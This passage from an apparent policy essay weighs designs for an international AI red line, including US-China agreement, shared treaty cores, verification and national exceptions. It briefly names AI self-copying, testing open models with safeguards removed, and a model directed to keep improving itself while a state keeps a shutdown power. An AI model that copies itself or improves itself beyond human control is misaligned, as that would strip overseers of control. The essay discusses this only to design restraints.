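The last option is for the United States and China to agree first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The two governments have reached an understanding on the role of humans in military decisions. According to AsiaOne, Scott Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Rivalry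 apparently doesn't rule out a narrow agreement, but a broader one looks unlikely for now because Trump opposes global rules on AI.

| Design | Clarity of threshold | Verification | Equal burden | Room for local justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One identical treaty | High, if states can agree on a number | Strong on paper, but needs access everywhere | Same limits, unequal power over them | Little |
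| Shared core, national implementation | High for the prohibited act | International audit of national systems | Same ban, unequal capacity to enforce it | Wide outside the core |
| Parallel national rules | Low, since each state sets its own | Weak without shared tests | Uneven | Very wide |
| United States and China first | Could be high, but vague so far | Two capable parties with little trust | Falls on the two leaders, but others have no say | Wide for both governments |

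The shared core looks best for this rule, because most of the damage in the worked example came from letting states define the terms or add exceptions. It could start as an agreement between the United States and China, as long as other countries could help revise the text before joining.

### Whether a red line can be adapted at all

A treaty could meet each of the concerns behind the five changes above without narrowing the ban, although the changes themselves seem to support the objection, which some supporters of red lines would raise, that any adaptation destroys them. The treaty could define authorization and let each state choose the agency that grants it. Its preamble could give security as a reason for the rule. Developers of open models could test them for self-copying, with the safeguards removed, before publishing the weights. The definition could say "or" instead of "and". A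 separate article could provide poorer countries with computing power and training. A government that rejected all of these alternatives would show that it wanted the exemption itself.

National law can still do harm if it interferes with inspections. The chemical weapons treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. This adaptation by a Western state weakened the treaty's verification but left its ban unchanged.

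The opposite objection, which is largely right, is that this worry about meaning is unnecessary because states can accept the same limit for different reasons. Scher and colleagues expect that some governments might support a halt to prevent unemployment or war, even if they do not fear misaligned AI. China's leaders have their own reasons to stop AI from becoming what Zhang Jun called a "runaway wild horse" in a 2023 speech that MIRI quotes. A Chinese official can cite Party doctrine and an American one can cite national security, as long as both apply the same test.

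Governments' reasons for accepting a red line start to matter when the test for crossing it leaves a case open. Suppose a ministry tells a model to keep improving itself but retains the power to switch it off. An official who mainly fears AI outside state control would see no violation, while a scientist who fears that nobody can predict the next version would see a serious violation. The agreement has to settle such cases in advance, for example by requiring a named person to approve each version after testing. A government's reasons also affect how long it keeps its promise. If it accepted the limit only because its laboratories were behind, it would have little reason to keep it once they caught up.
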